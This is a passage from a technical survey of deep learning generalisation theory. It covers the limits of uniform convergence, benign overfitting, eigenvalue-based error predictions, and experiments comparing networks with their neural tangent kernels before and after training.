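Bounds of this kind rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this reliance may be why such bounds fail. They trained five-layer networks on n MNIST examples, one example per step, without label noise. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

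They then constructed a linear classifier for which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label and D coordinates of Gaussian noise with a total variance of 32. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to Σyᵢxᵢ.

Let n be 1,000 and D be a million. On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the output in the correct direction, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is therefore wrong on about four in 100,000 new inputs. On a training input, the noise contributes a further 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain that input's own noise.

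If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the signal and labels, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes −32, so the classifier misclassifies all of these inputs. Since the noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. A bound that holds for nearly all datasets and all typical trained classifiers must also cover this classifier on the reversed dataset, where its test error is near 0 and its error on the sample is 1. This makes the bound close to 1, even though every classifier in the class has test error near 0. The norm-based bound is no better, because the weight vector has length 6√n, and dividing by the margin of 36 gives a bound of about 1.9 at every n.

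Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on fresh data kept falling as they added training data.

Bartlett and Long replied that this failure is harmless because a guarantee only has to exclude classifiers with high test error and low training error. The classifier that causes the failure has low test error but high error on one sample. Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but noted that existing techniques control the gap between training and test error in both directions.

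Bartlett and Long then proved a different negative result, for minimum-norm linear regression. They considered bounds computed only from the learned function, the number of examples n and the confidence level, and required that a bound not worsen too quickly as data are added. For some ordinary distributions, the error above the best possible falls like 1/√n, but any valid bound of this type often stays above a fixed constant. This happens because nearly the same learned functions can also arise in a setting where test inputs often repeat training inputs, and there fitting the noise substantially increases the error. The bound cannot differ between the two settings, so it must be large in both.

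Another reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), applies uniform convergence to a surrogate, the function that the same algorithm would have learned from labels without noise. It separately bounds the difference between this surrogate and the function actually learned. This gives good error bounds for linear regression, but it does not show that a small norm is what matters for generalization (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, 2021).

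Koehler and colleagues kept the norm but considered only functions that fit the training data exactly. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, they proved that every such function with norm at most B has a test squared error of at most

B²·E‖x‖²/n

times a factor that approaches 1. Belkin's objection was that a bound would need an accurate constant and some information about the noise. This one has both, because fitting noise raises the norm. In the example with 10% of labels randomised, the lower limit on B²/n was 0.19, exactly the variance of the noise. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the bound for the minimum-norm interpolant converges to the noise variance, which is the lowest error any method can reach.

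Bartlett and Long's theorem does not exclude this bound, because the bound relies on the training error being zero. A norm can thus explain benign overfitting in at least one setting. Koehler and colleagues suspect that the result holds more widely, but they prove it only for Gaussian inputs, and the kernel features of real images are not Gaussian.

### Predicting the error from eigenvalues

A worst-case bound must hold for every function in a ball, but one can instead estimate the interpolant's average error for a given kernel and target. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) derives such estimates from the kernel's eigenvalues, and *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler derivation.

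Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues, cᵢ the target's coefficients along the eigenfunctions and σ² the variance of the label noise. For an exact fit to n examples, first find the positive number κ for which

n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The term Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the "learnability" of the i-th eigenfunction, the fraction of that component that the interpolant recovers on average. The predicted squared error on noisy test labels is

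(Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²cᵢ² + σ²) / (1 − ΣLᵢ²/n)

As n grows, κ falls, and the kernel learns eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues prove that the average learnabilities sum to exactly n, which sharpens the earlier dimension count. A kernel can therefore learn one function better only by learning others worse. The error formula is an approximation because it treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. The evidence for this assumption is experimental.

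Suppose a kernel has 10 strong eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.05 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.0005. With 100 examples, κ is 0.005. The learnability is 10/11 for each strong eigenfunction and 1/11 for each weak one, and the learnabilities sum to 100, the number of examples. For a noiseless target with mean square 1, the predicted error is 0.0099 if the target consists of strong eigenfunctions and 0.99 if it consists of weak ones.

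The strong target has norm 4.5, so the norm-based bound is 0.89. The squared error is 0.0099, so the average absolute error is at most 0.1, far below the bound. The weak target has norm 45, so the norms do correctly rank the strong target as easier.

In *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, Simon (2021) reports that the predictions closely match the measured errors of networks on four Boolean functions as the training set grows. He also finds that infinite-width results usually become accurate at widths of only a few hundred. The Boolean tasks are small and artificial. The formula also needs the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which are rarely available for real data.

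In a more demanding test, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022, *More Than a Toy*) computed the empirical tangent kernels of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet, and used them to fit other image datasets. With a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the interpolant's norm divided by √n rose as they added data, so the norm-based bound rose while the test error fell. They found the same pattern across models and datasets. When the labels are clean, the target's norm is at least as large as the interpolant's, so they suggest treating the target's norm as effectively infinite, which agrees with the estimates by Chen and colleagues.

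A formula from 1978, generalised cross-validation, predicted the test error accurately from the training data alone. It applies to kernel ridge regression with penalty λ and estimates the test error as

training error / (average of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ))²

where the λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by n. If the average is 0.1, for example, a training error of 0.002 predicts a test error of 0.2. The estimate is closely related to the eigenvalue theory, in which the ratio of training to test error is (λ/κ)². Wei and colleagues found it accurate over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties, for random and pretrained networks alike. One of the kernels, from a pretrained ResNet-34, reached a test error of 19.9% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so the method works for kernels that perform well on realistic tasks.

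Wei and colleagues also used the theory to study why pretrained kernels generalise better than random ones. The pretrained kernels had less favourable eigenvalues, but the targets lay more along their leading eigenfunctions. Predicting generalisation therefore requires knowing how much of the target lies along each eigenfunction, which neither the eigenvalues alone nor the norm can show.

### When fitting noise is harmless

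The error formula multiplies the contribution of the noise by 1/(1 − ΣLᵢ²/n). This factor is 1.2 in the example with 1,000 weak eigenfunctions, so fitting the noise adds only 20% to the error that noisy test labels make unavoidable. Replacing the 1,000 weak eigenfunctions with 100 that have ten times the eigenvalue raises the factor to 11. With only 110 eigenfunctions for 100 examples, there are few ways to fit the noise, and most of them change the function everywhere. When there are 1,010, each weak eigenfunction fits a little of the noise and has little effect on new inputs.

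The theorems for linear regression have similar conditions. Koehler and colleagues require the number of strong directions to be small compared with n, and the effective number of weak ones, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², to be large compared with n. They also require the target's norm to be small enough relative to the total variance of the weak directions, so a norm still matters, but only alongside the eigenvalues.

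Common kernels do not meet these conditions when the input dimension is fixed and n grows. *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly* (Li, Zhang and Lin, 2023) studied kernels whose i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−β), which include the Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel on a sphere. With noisy labels, the interpolant's error eventually exceeds σ²n^(−ε), up to a constant, for any ε above zero, so it shrinks more slowly than any power of n, if it shrinks at all. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* has since ruled out convergence to zero in its own setting.

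Li and colleagues start their proof from ridge regression with penalty λ, where noise adds an error of about σ²λ^(−1/β)/n. They show that this estimate holds for penalties almost as small as n^(−β), where the error from noise barely shrinks as n grows. Removing the penalty can only increase that error. They conclude that very wide networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly also generalise poorly, and that benign overfitting in practice needs another explanation.

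Fitting noisy labels may reduce accuracy only slightly. For eigenvalues that shrink like i^(−β), the noise factor in the eigenvalue formula approaches β. For the Laplace and tangent kernels β is 1 + 1/d, so fitting the noise adds σ²/d to the error. This doubles the contribution of the noise when d = 1 but increases it by only 7% when d = 15. With 10% of two-class labels randomised, the added error in 15 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.11, while the correct output is 0.9 or −0.9, so it would almost never change the predicted class. This may be why Belkin and colleagues saw so little loss of accuracy on real data, although in theory the added error never disappears. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink faster than any power, so in fixed dimension its noise factor eventually grows without limit.

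Belkin gives a geometric picture of why higher dimensions help. The example is a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three) with a training example at each corner and a prediction that varies linearly between the corners. If the correct label is +1 everywhere but noise has changed one corner to −1, the prediction is wrong only in a smaller copy of the simplex at that corner, with half the side length. In d dimensions, this copy makes up 1/2^d of the volume, which is half in one dimension and about 0.1% in ten.

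## Experiments comparing networks with their tangent kernels

Researchers can train a network and a kernel machine that uses the network's tangent kernel on the same data, then compare their test errors. In the kernel regime the errors should be nearly equal, apart from the effect of the network's random starting function. Researchers have made this comparison since 2019, mostly on the classification of small images. Kernels often did as well as networks or better when training sets were small or the networks were fully connected. Convolutional networks usually did better than their kernels on larger training sets, and in the most careful comparison their error also fell faster than the kernels' as the data increased.

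### What a comparison can show

A full comparison involves three models: the network, a kernel machine using the network's empirical tangent kernel at the starting weights, and a kernel machine using the limiting tangent kernel. Using the empirical kernel amounts to training the network's linear approximation around its starting weights. With the tangent-kernel scaling and a small enough learning rate, all three models agree at infinite width. At ordinary widths, the network differs from the empirical kernel machine because its gradients change during training. The two kernel machines differ because the empirical kernel is only a random approximation to the limiting one.

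A gap in test error shows that the network has not learned the kernel's minimum-norm interpolant, at that width and with that amount of data. Another fixed kernel might still match the network. The comparison does not measure the network's norm, but if the network fits the training labels exactly and has a lower test error than the interpolant, it does so despite having a larger norm, possibly an infinite one.

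### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Many end with global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over all positions, so shifting the image hardly changes the output. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* gave the first efficient exact algorithm for computing the limiting tangent kernels of convolutional networks, and compared these kernels with networks of 1,024 filters per layer. Kernels and networks were both fitted with the squared loss, without weight decay or data augmentation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

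| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel derived from a network. Networks with pooling and four or more layers still beat their kernels by 5 to 7 points. Without pooling, the kernels beat the shallower networks but lost to the deeper ones, because adding layers greatly improved the networks' accuracy and hardly improved the kernels'.

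In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) examined why the results differ between architectures. They trained basic networks with either three fully connected layers of 2,048 units or eight convolutional layers of 512 filters, using a small learning rate and no weight decay. In separate experiments, they subtracted each network's starting output and averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different random starts. The figures are again test accuracies on CIFAR-10.

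| Architecture | Network | Starting output subtracted | Average of 64 networks | Limiting kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 56.7 | 60.8 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.3 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 |

Averaging made the fully connected networks as accurate as their kernel. A single network's predictions vary with its random starting weights. Kernel regression with the limiting kernel does not have this variation, which accounts for most of the kernel's advantage. For networks with pooling, the average of 64 networks beat the kernel by seven points, so these networks must have learned something that the kernel could not.

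The second column is relevant to Chen and colleagues' later argument that a random starting function should ruin generalisation on images if kernel theory applied. Subtracting the starting function raised accuracy by about five points for the fully connected network and one point for the pooled network. These gains are modest compared with the theory's asymptotic prediction. In the tangent-kernel scaling, subtraction lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network without pooling from 60.7% to 58.1%.

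Lee and colleagues also identified a weakness of the kernel for convolutional networks without pooling. In the infinite-width limit, sharing filters across positions has no effect on such a network's output. Sharing can help a finite network, but apparently only well outside the kernel regime. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow network trained with weight decay lost much less.

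The training method made an even larger difference. In the tangent-kernel scaling, weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the network without pooling from 60.7% to 75.9%, compared with 66.8% for its kernel. Data augmentation also reversed the result for fully connected networks. With augmentation, weight decay, early stopping and a larger learning rate, a fully connected network reached 67.4%, while the best version of its tangent kernel with augmented data reached 61.5%.

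The kernel without pooling scored close to 66% in both papers, while the corresponding network scored between 57% and 76%. The result of a single accuracy comparison therefore depends heavily on how well the network was trained. The basic comparison by Lee and colleagues also slightly favoured the kernels, because they tuned a penalty on the kernel's norm but did not regularise the basic networks.

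### Small training sets

Kernels did best relative to networks when data were scarce. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, tested both on 90 small classification datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. Support vector machines with the tangent kernel averaged 81.95% accuracy, compared with 81.02% for networks in the corresponding scaling and 81.56% for random forests, previously the best method on this benchmark. The accuracies of the network and the kernel were within five percentage points of each other on every dataset, while those of other methods sometimes differed from them by 20.

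Arora and colleagues also trained on small random samples of CIFAR-10. With 320 images, a 14-layer convolutional kernel reached 36.57% accuracy and ResNet-34, a standard residual network, reached 33.15%. With 1,280 images, ResNet-34 was slightly ahead, at 49.14% to 48.86%. ResNet-34 is not a finite version of that kernel's architecture, so this part of the experiment compares two good methods more than it tests the theory. They suggest that the kernel's predictions vary less, which matters most when there is little data.

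Small training sets also keep networks closer to the kernel regime. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained networks and their linear approximations to tell the groups apart. Some networks did much better than their approximations, mostly on the larger training sets. With few examples, the networks found good solutions close to their starting weights, where the linear approximation is more accurate. This agrees with the earlier analysis of wide networks, because fitting more examples can only increase the norm of the learned change, and the departure from linearity grows with that norm.

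### How fast the error falls

Which model is better can depend on the size of the training set, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. They measured the error at several training-set sizes and estimated an exponent β such that it shrinks roughly like n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples.

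Measuring a rate requires a lot of data, so the first task used images of dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, a large collection of realistic synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The second task used photographs of house numbers (SVHN), labeled by whether the digit was odd or even. The main network was convolutional, with 64 filters in its first layer.

They matched the three models closely. All used the tangent-kernel scaling, the squared loss and stochastic gradient descent with the same batch size, learning rate and momentum. They stopped each model at its lowest test error, which makes every model look slightly better than it would in practice. For each exponent β, the table also gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error, 2^(1/β).

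| Model | β, dogs and horses | Data to halve the error | β, odd or even digits | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times | 0.28 | 12 times |
| Limiting kernel | 0.213 | 26 times | 0.22 | 23 times |
| Empirical kernel | 0.185 | 42 times | 0.19 | 38 times |

On dogs and horses, cutting the error to a quarter would take about 90 times as much data for the network and 670 times as much for the limiting kernel. A difference in exponents is a more serious problem for the kernel explanation than a fixed difference in accuracy, because the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's grows as data are added.

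Vyas and colleagues fitted the curve A(1/n + α)^β, where the constant α allows the error to level off above zero. The factors in the table are approximate because they ignore this levelling off. The network's measured error on dogs and horses fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000. Halving the error took about 10 times as much data starting from 500 examples, but about 18 times as much starting from 2,000.

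As in the other small-data experiments, the network had no advantage over the limiting kernel on the smallest dog-and-horse training sets. On the digits, the network did better than the kernel at every training-set size. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the tangent kernel may be poorly suited to a parity task.

Several checks make it unlikely that a detail of the training caused the gap. The network's exponent was 0.294 when each step used the full training set and 0.310 without momentum. Setting the network's initial output to zero changed its error with 64,000 examples only from 4.12% to 4.15%. Solving the kernel problem directly, with the best penalty on the norm, gave worse results than stopping gradient descent early.

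Training to convergence without early stopping gave exponents of 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the limiting kernel. This version is the most relevant to norms, because both models then fit the training labels almost exactly. The kernel machine had the smallest norm possible for such a fit, yet its error fell more slowly than the network's. A smaller norm in the limiting kernel's space therefore does not explain why the network generalised well on these tasks.

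Vyas and colleagues also tried a quadratic approximation, which adds the next term of the network's expansion around its starting weights. Its error also fell more slowly than the network's, so a small correction to the linear theory would not eliminate the difference. But a kernel machine using the tangent kernel at the trained weights had nearly the same error as the network.

### The effect of width

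The exponent changed little with width over the range that Vyas and colleagues tested, although wider networks might be expected to resemble the limiting kernel more closely. On dogs and horses, it was 0.276 with 16 filters in the first layer, 0.307 with 64 and 0.279 with 1,024. All three are well above the limiting kernel's 0.213.

In the tangent-kernel scaling, the exponent must eventually fall to the kernel's value as width grows. A network that beats its limiting kernel at ordinary widths must therefore get worse at some larger width. Vyas and colleagues saw this begin with 4,000 dog and horse images. As they widened the network, its error first fell, then began to rise towards the limiting kernel's error. The empirical kernel's error fell steadily towards the same value. The rise was clearer on the digits, where they could test networks with up to 4,096 filters because the training set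 had only 1,000 images.

This result may seem to conflict with the common experience that larger networks do better. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy rose with width for fully connected networks and for convolutional networks with pooling. For convolutional networks without pooling, in the tangent-kernel scaling, an intermediate width was best. The findings are compatible if the accuracy of pooled networks starts to fall only beyond the widths they tested. In the tangent-kernel scaling, their pooled network reached 80.6% accuracy with 512 filters per layer and its limiting kernel reached 77.0%, so at a small learning rate the network's accuracy must eventually fall as width grows. This argument does not apply to scalings that allow hidden units to keep learning features at infinite width, such as the mean-field scaling, because the network does not approach the tangent kernel.

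The theorems about the kernel regime usually require the width to be much larger than the number of training examples. Vyas and colleagues point out that practical networks nearly always have a width smaller than the number of examples, even when they have enough weights to fit all their data. For example, a network with 1,024 filters trained on 64,000 examples is too narrow for these theorems, though it may be very wide by everyday standards.

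### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate affected the exponent more than the width did. For the dogs and horses, tripling the rate raised the network's exponent to 0.333, and dividing it by 10 lowered the exponent to 0.262. With a rate 1,000 times lower, the exponent was only 0.204, slightly below the limiting kernel's 0.213 but still above the empirical kernel's 0.185. Much of the network's advantage on this task therefore seems to depend on steps of ordinary size, whereas the kernel theorem assumes infinitesimally small ones.

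Vyas and colleagues could not establish whether the advantage would vanish. They tested the lowest learning rate at only one width on this task, and the results might have changed further at still lower rates. They also used a synthetic task whose inputs were 30 random signs with added noise and whose label was the product of the first two signs. As the learning rate fell, the network's error on this synthetic task settled below that of both kernels. Large steps improved the result, but the network beat the kernels without them. This agrees with the theory of lower bounds, since a fully connected network's limiting kernel cannot favour the two relevant coordinates over the other 28.

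### Tasks that favour the kernel

On some tasks, tangent kernels outperform their networks, even with large training sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with the signs of an eigenfunction of the network's initial tangent kernel. They repeated this for eigenfunctions with progressively smaller eigenvalues, using several architectures up to ResNet-18. The networks' linear approximations learned these labels much better than the networks did.

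This is a hard test for a network, because the labels match one of the initial kernel's own features and have no other obvious structure. Training quickly changed the network's kernel, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the network's worse performance to this change. Adapting the kernel thus helps on some tasks and hurts on others. They conclude that researchers should ask which properties of standard tasks make networks adapt to them so well.

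Both the networks and the linear approximations nevertheless became less accurate as the eigenvalue fell. ResNet-18 also needed more training steps for the smaller eigenvalues, and its weights moved further. The kernel norm is larger for smaller eigenvalues, so it ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty even though the networks were not behaving like the kernel.

The ordering also held on another set of tasks, where the label depended on which side of a flat boundary the input fell. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked the boundaries by the energy of the label function under the initial tangent kernel, where low energy means a large norm, as in the counting argument. Convolutional networks did better on boundaries with higher energy, as expected from the kernel, but this time they were much more accurate than their linear approximations.

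These experiments suggest that the kernel norm can help predict which of two labellings of the same images will be harder for a network to learn, much as the label-dependent bound tracked the effect of random labels. The norm does not predict how large the network's error will be, or whether the network or the kernel will do better.

### Optimisation, exploration and forgetting

The theory of the kernel regime predicts more than accuracy. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three of its other predictions on commonly used networks.

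The first study concerned natural gradient descent, a training method that uses information about curvature to choose better steps. Theory guarantees fast convergence if the kernel matrix is invertible and the gradients change little within a certain distance of the starting weights. On a toy problem with 16 training points, a network with one hidden layer met the first condition at a width of about 500 but failed the second even with 10 million hidden units. The theoretical bound on the change in this network's gradients shrinks only like m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so reducing the bound tenfold requires a million times as many units. A wide residual network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the second condition by many orders of magnitude.

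This is limited evidence against the kernel regime. The conditions are sufficient for fast convergence but not necessary. Wenger and colleagues also checked the gradients at random points three times as far from initialization as the linear model could need to move, and training might never reach such points. The results show that the guarantee does not apply to these networks, but they do not measure how far the kernels change during training.

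The second prediction concerned programs that learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Such a program needs a measure of how uncertain its estimates are, and kernel theory gives a formula for how much it should explore. In experiments based on UCI datasets, programs that used this formula explored far too much and often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference. A small constant amount of exploration worked best, though one would not know the right constant in advance.

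The third test is the most informative about whether practical networks are in the kernel regime. Networks that learn several tasks in sequence tend to forget the first ones, and earlier work had suggested that wide networks forget less because their weights barely change. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a network with one hidden layer on rotated handwritten digits, where the relative change in the weights approached zero as the width grew. But wide residual networks trained to high accuracy on each task did not forget less as they became wider, and their weights continued to change substantially even at widths beyond those used in practice.

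### Other architectures and better kernels

In 2026, *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* summarised the earlier evidence by saying that state-of-the-art networks consistently and substantially outperform kernels built from random starting weights. That is a fair description of well-trained convolutional networks on large image collections, but not of the experiments with fully connected networks and small datasets, where kernels did well. In a review, Huang and Deng name the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier for the theory. The comparisons above used fully connected and convolutional networks, so they give no direct evidence about transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

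These experiments also don't rule out better fixed kernels. Lee and colleagues found that the tangent kernel was usually less accurate than another kernel derived from the same architecture, the covariance of the random starting function. Using that kernel corresponds to training only the output layer. For pooled convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 77.0% for the tangent kernel.

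Lee and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a form of whitening, which reduces the correlations between neighbouring pixels. It raised the pooled tangent kernel's accuracy to 83.2%. The network reached 84.9% with the same preparation, so the gap shrank to less than two points. Adding data augmentation brought the covariance kernel to 84.8%. Lee and colleagues also cite a kernel by Shankar and colleagues that does not correspond to any finite network and reached 89.8%, although its designers had tuned it on the test images.

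Vyas and colleagues note that they compared each network only with its own tangent kernel and that a better kernel might exist. Finding a kernel that matched a network's accuracy would still not show that the network had a small norm in that kernel's space. In the MNIST comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate kernel had the larger norm.

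## Measurements of the kernel after training

The tangent kernel at a network's final weights, called the after-kernel, can match the network's accuracy where the starting kernel cannot. A trained network might therefore have a small norm in its after-kernel even if its norm in the starting kernel is huge or infinite. In one important case, the network provably has the smallest after-kernel norm of any function that fits the data with the same margin. But this is also true of a network that has memorised random labels, so a guarantee of generalisation must account for how training produced the kernel.

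### The smallest norm in its own kernel

A ReLU network with L layers of weights w and no biases is homogeneous, so it always lies in its after-kernel's space, with norm at most ‖w‖/L. Long tested a stronger claim that goes back to Lyu and Li. Under certain conditions, such a network is equivalent to a support vector machine with the after-kernel, which means it has the smallest norm of any function with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

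The claim concerns two-class problems with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and the cross-entropy loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing but their direction settles. Rescale them so that the smallest margin, yᵢf(w, xᵢ), is 1. In the limit of long training, the weights then satisfy

w = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇f(w, xᵢ)

where each αᵢ is at least zero, and positive only for examples whose margin is exactly 1. This is a necessary condition for w to be the shortest weight vector with these margins. For a network the condition is not sufficient, because the problem is not convex. But if we hold the gradients ∇f(w, xᵢ) fixed and treat them as features, the same equation is the optimality condition for a support vector machine. That problem is convex, so the condition guarantees a true minimum, and the network's norm in its after-kernel is exactly ‖w‖/L.

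Long's experiments used standard architectures on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For much of training, a support vector machine with the network's current tangent kernel did better than the network, which later caught up. Larger learning rates produced better kernels.

The argument does not depend on the labels being correct. A network trained for long enough after fitting random labels also has the smallest possible norm in its own after-kernel, so having the smallest norm is not evidence that a network generalises.

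### Refitting the after-kernel

Vyas and colleagues tested how much of a network's accuracy its after-kernel can account for. They trained a network on n examples, computed the after-kernel, discarded the learned function, and fitted the kernel to the same examples, starting from the zero function. They had to discard the learned function because a linear approximation that kept it would start with the network's accuracy. The resulting predictor's test error was close to the network's at every training-set size, and it stayed close when they fitted the kernel to n fresh examples instead.

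They then asked how much data the kernel itself needs. On the dogs-and-horses task, they trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 examples and fitted each after-kernel to only 500 examples. The error kept falling over the whole range, so the kernel was still improving at the largest size. They also froze kernels after training on a fixed number of examples and measured how quickly the error fell as they fitted those kernels to more data.

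| Model | Exponent β | Data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Kernel at the starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Kernel after training on 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

A kernel shaped by 64,000 labels already gives a low error when fitted to 500 examples, which leaves less to gain from further data. The low exponents of learned kernels therefore do not mean that they are worse than random ones. But no frozen kernel improved as fast as the network, because the network's kernel also gets better as the training set grows.

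### Whether the kernel settles early

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) reported that most of the kernel's change happens early in training. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tracked the direction of its kernel matrix, ignoring overall scale. The kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs (passes through the data), then at a slow, roughly constant speed. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled reductions in the rate did not cause it.

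They also trained the network normally for some number of epochs and then switched to its linear approximation. Switching after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than using the linear approximation from the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave essentially the same accuracy as full training. During the first few epochs, ordinary training did better than the linear approximation even at a very low learning rate, so large steps were not the only source of the difference.

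The setup of this test partly guarantees its result, because the linear approximation keeps everything the network learned before the switch. Vyas and colleagues instead discarded the learned function at each point in training and refitted the kernel alone. With 64,000 training images, the kernel's error stayed nearly constant for about half an epoch. It then fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes until the network's training error dropped below 5%, at 32 epochs.

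A straight line on logarithmic axes can look like a sudden slowdown on linear ones. If the error halves whenever training time quadruples, for example, it might fall from 40% to 20% between epochs 1 and 4, and then take until epoch 16 to reach 10%. Vyas and colleagues consider their results compatible with the earlier measurements and dispute only that the kernel passes through a distinct transition. In both studies the kernel was still changing well after the first few epochs.

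### Alignment with the labels

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, describe one way a trained network can be a kernel machine with its final kernel even though the kernel changed during training. In this mechanism, which they call silent alignment, the kernel aligns with the labels while the network's output is still close to zero. After that, the kernel changes only in overall scale, which affects how fast the network trains but not which function it learns. The final function is then the minimum-norm interpolant for the final kernel.

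Very small starting weights make this possible. When a two-layer linear network with starting weights of scale σ learns a target of size s, its kernel changes direction in a time of about 1/s, while the loss starts to fall only after about ln(s/σ²)/s. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are about 1 and 9. The analysis assumes whitened inputs, which have the same variance in every direction.

Atanasov and colleagues saw the effect in a ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. Alignment was complete by about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images, but regression with the initial kernel did not. Without whitening, the kernel kept changing direction while the loss fell, and regression with the final kernel matched the network less closely, though on CIFAR-10 images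 it still predicted the network's outputs much better than regression with the initial kernel did.

In the linear case we can compute how alignment changes the norm. For a target β·x with ‖β‖ = 1 and a network with L layers, the final kernel is

k(x, x′) = x·x′ + (L − 1)(β·x)(β·x′)

The learned function β·x has squared norm 1/L, while a linear function of the same size in any perpendicular direction has squared norm 1. With 100 inputs of variance 1 and 10,000 training examples, the norm-based bound computed from the norm of β·x and the average of k(x, x) is 0.2 for one layer, 0.066 for ten and 0.028 for a hundred.

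With very small starting weights, the networks in all three cases reach the minimum-norm solution of ordinary linear regression, so their trained functions and test errors are identical. The bound has become seven times smaller only because the kernel changed, which shows that a norm in a learned kernel can be misleading.

Researchers often measure alignment instead of the norm. For a kernel matrix K and labels y, it is

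yᵀKy / (‖K‖·‖y‖²)

where ‖K‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ, the matrix of the one-function kernel. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the tangent kernel of a network trained on MNIST moved towards this form.

High alignment does not imply a small norm. Suppose 99% of the labels' squared length lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and the rest along one with eigenvalue 0.0001. The alignment is 0.99, but the small component makes the squared norm about 100 times as large as it would otherwise be.

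Strong alignment on the training data also does not guarantee good predictions. Canatar and Pehlevan compared 36 residual networks on CIFAR-10, using kernels whose features are the outputs of a hidden layer. All the networks fitted more than 95% of the training labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%. One had nearly perfect alignment in its last two hidden layers but a test accuracy of only 75.2%. Training-data alignment averaged over all the layers predicted test accuracy better than alignment in the last layer alone, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.53.

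### Path kernels

An exact formula relates every network trained by gradient flow to its changing tangent kernel. Integrating the training equation over time gives

f(w_T, x) = f(w₀, x) − Σ ∫ k_t(x, xᵢ) rᵢ(t) dt

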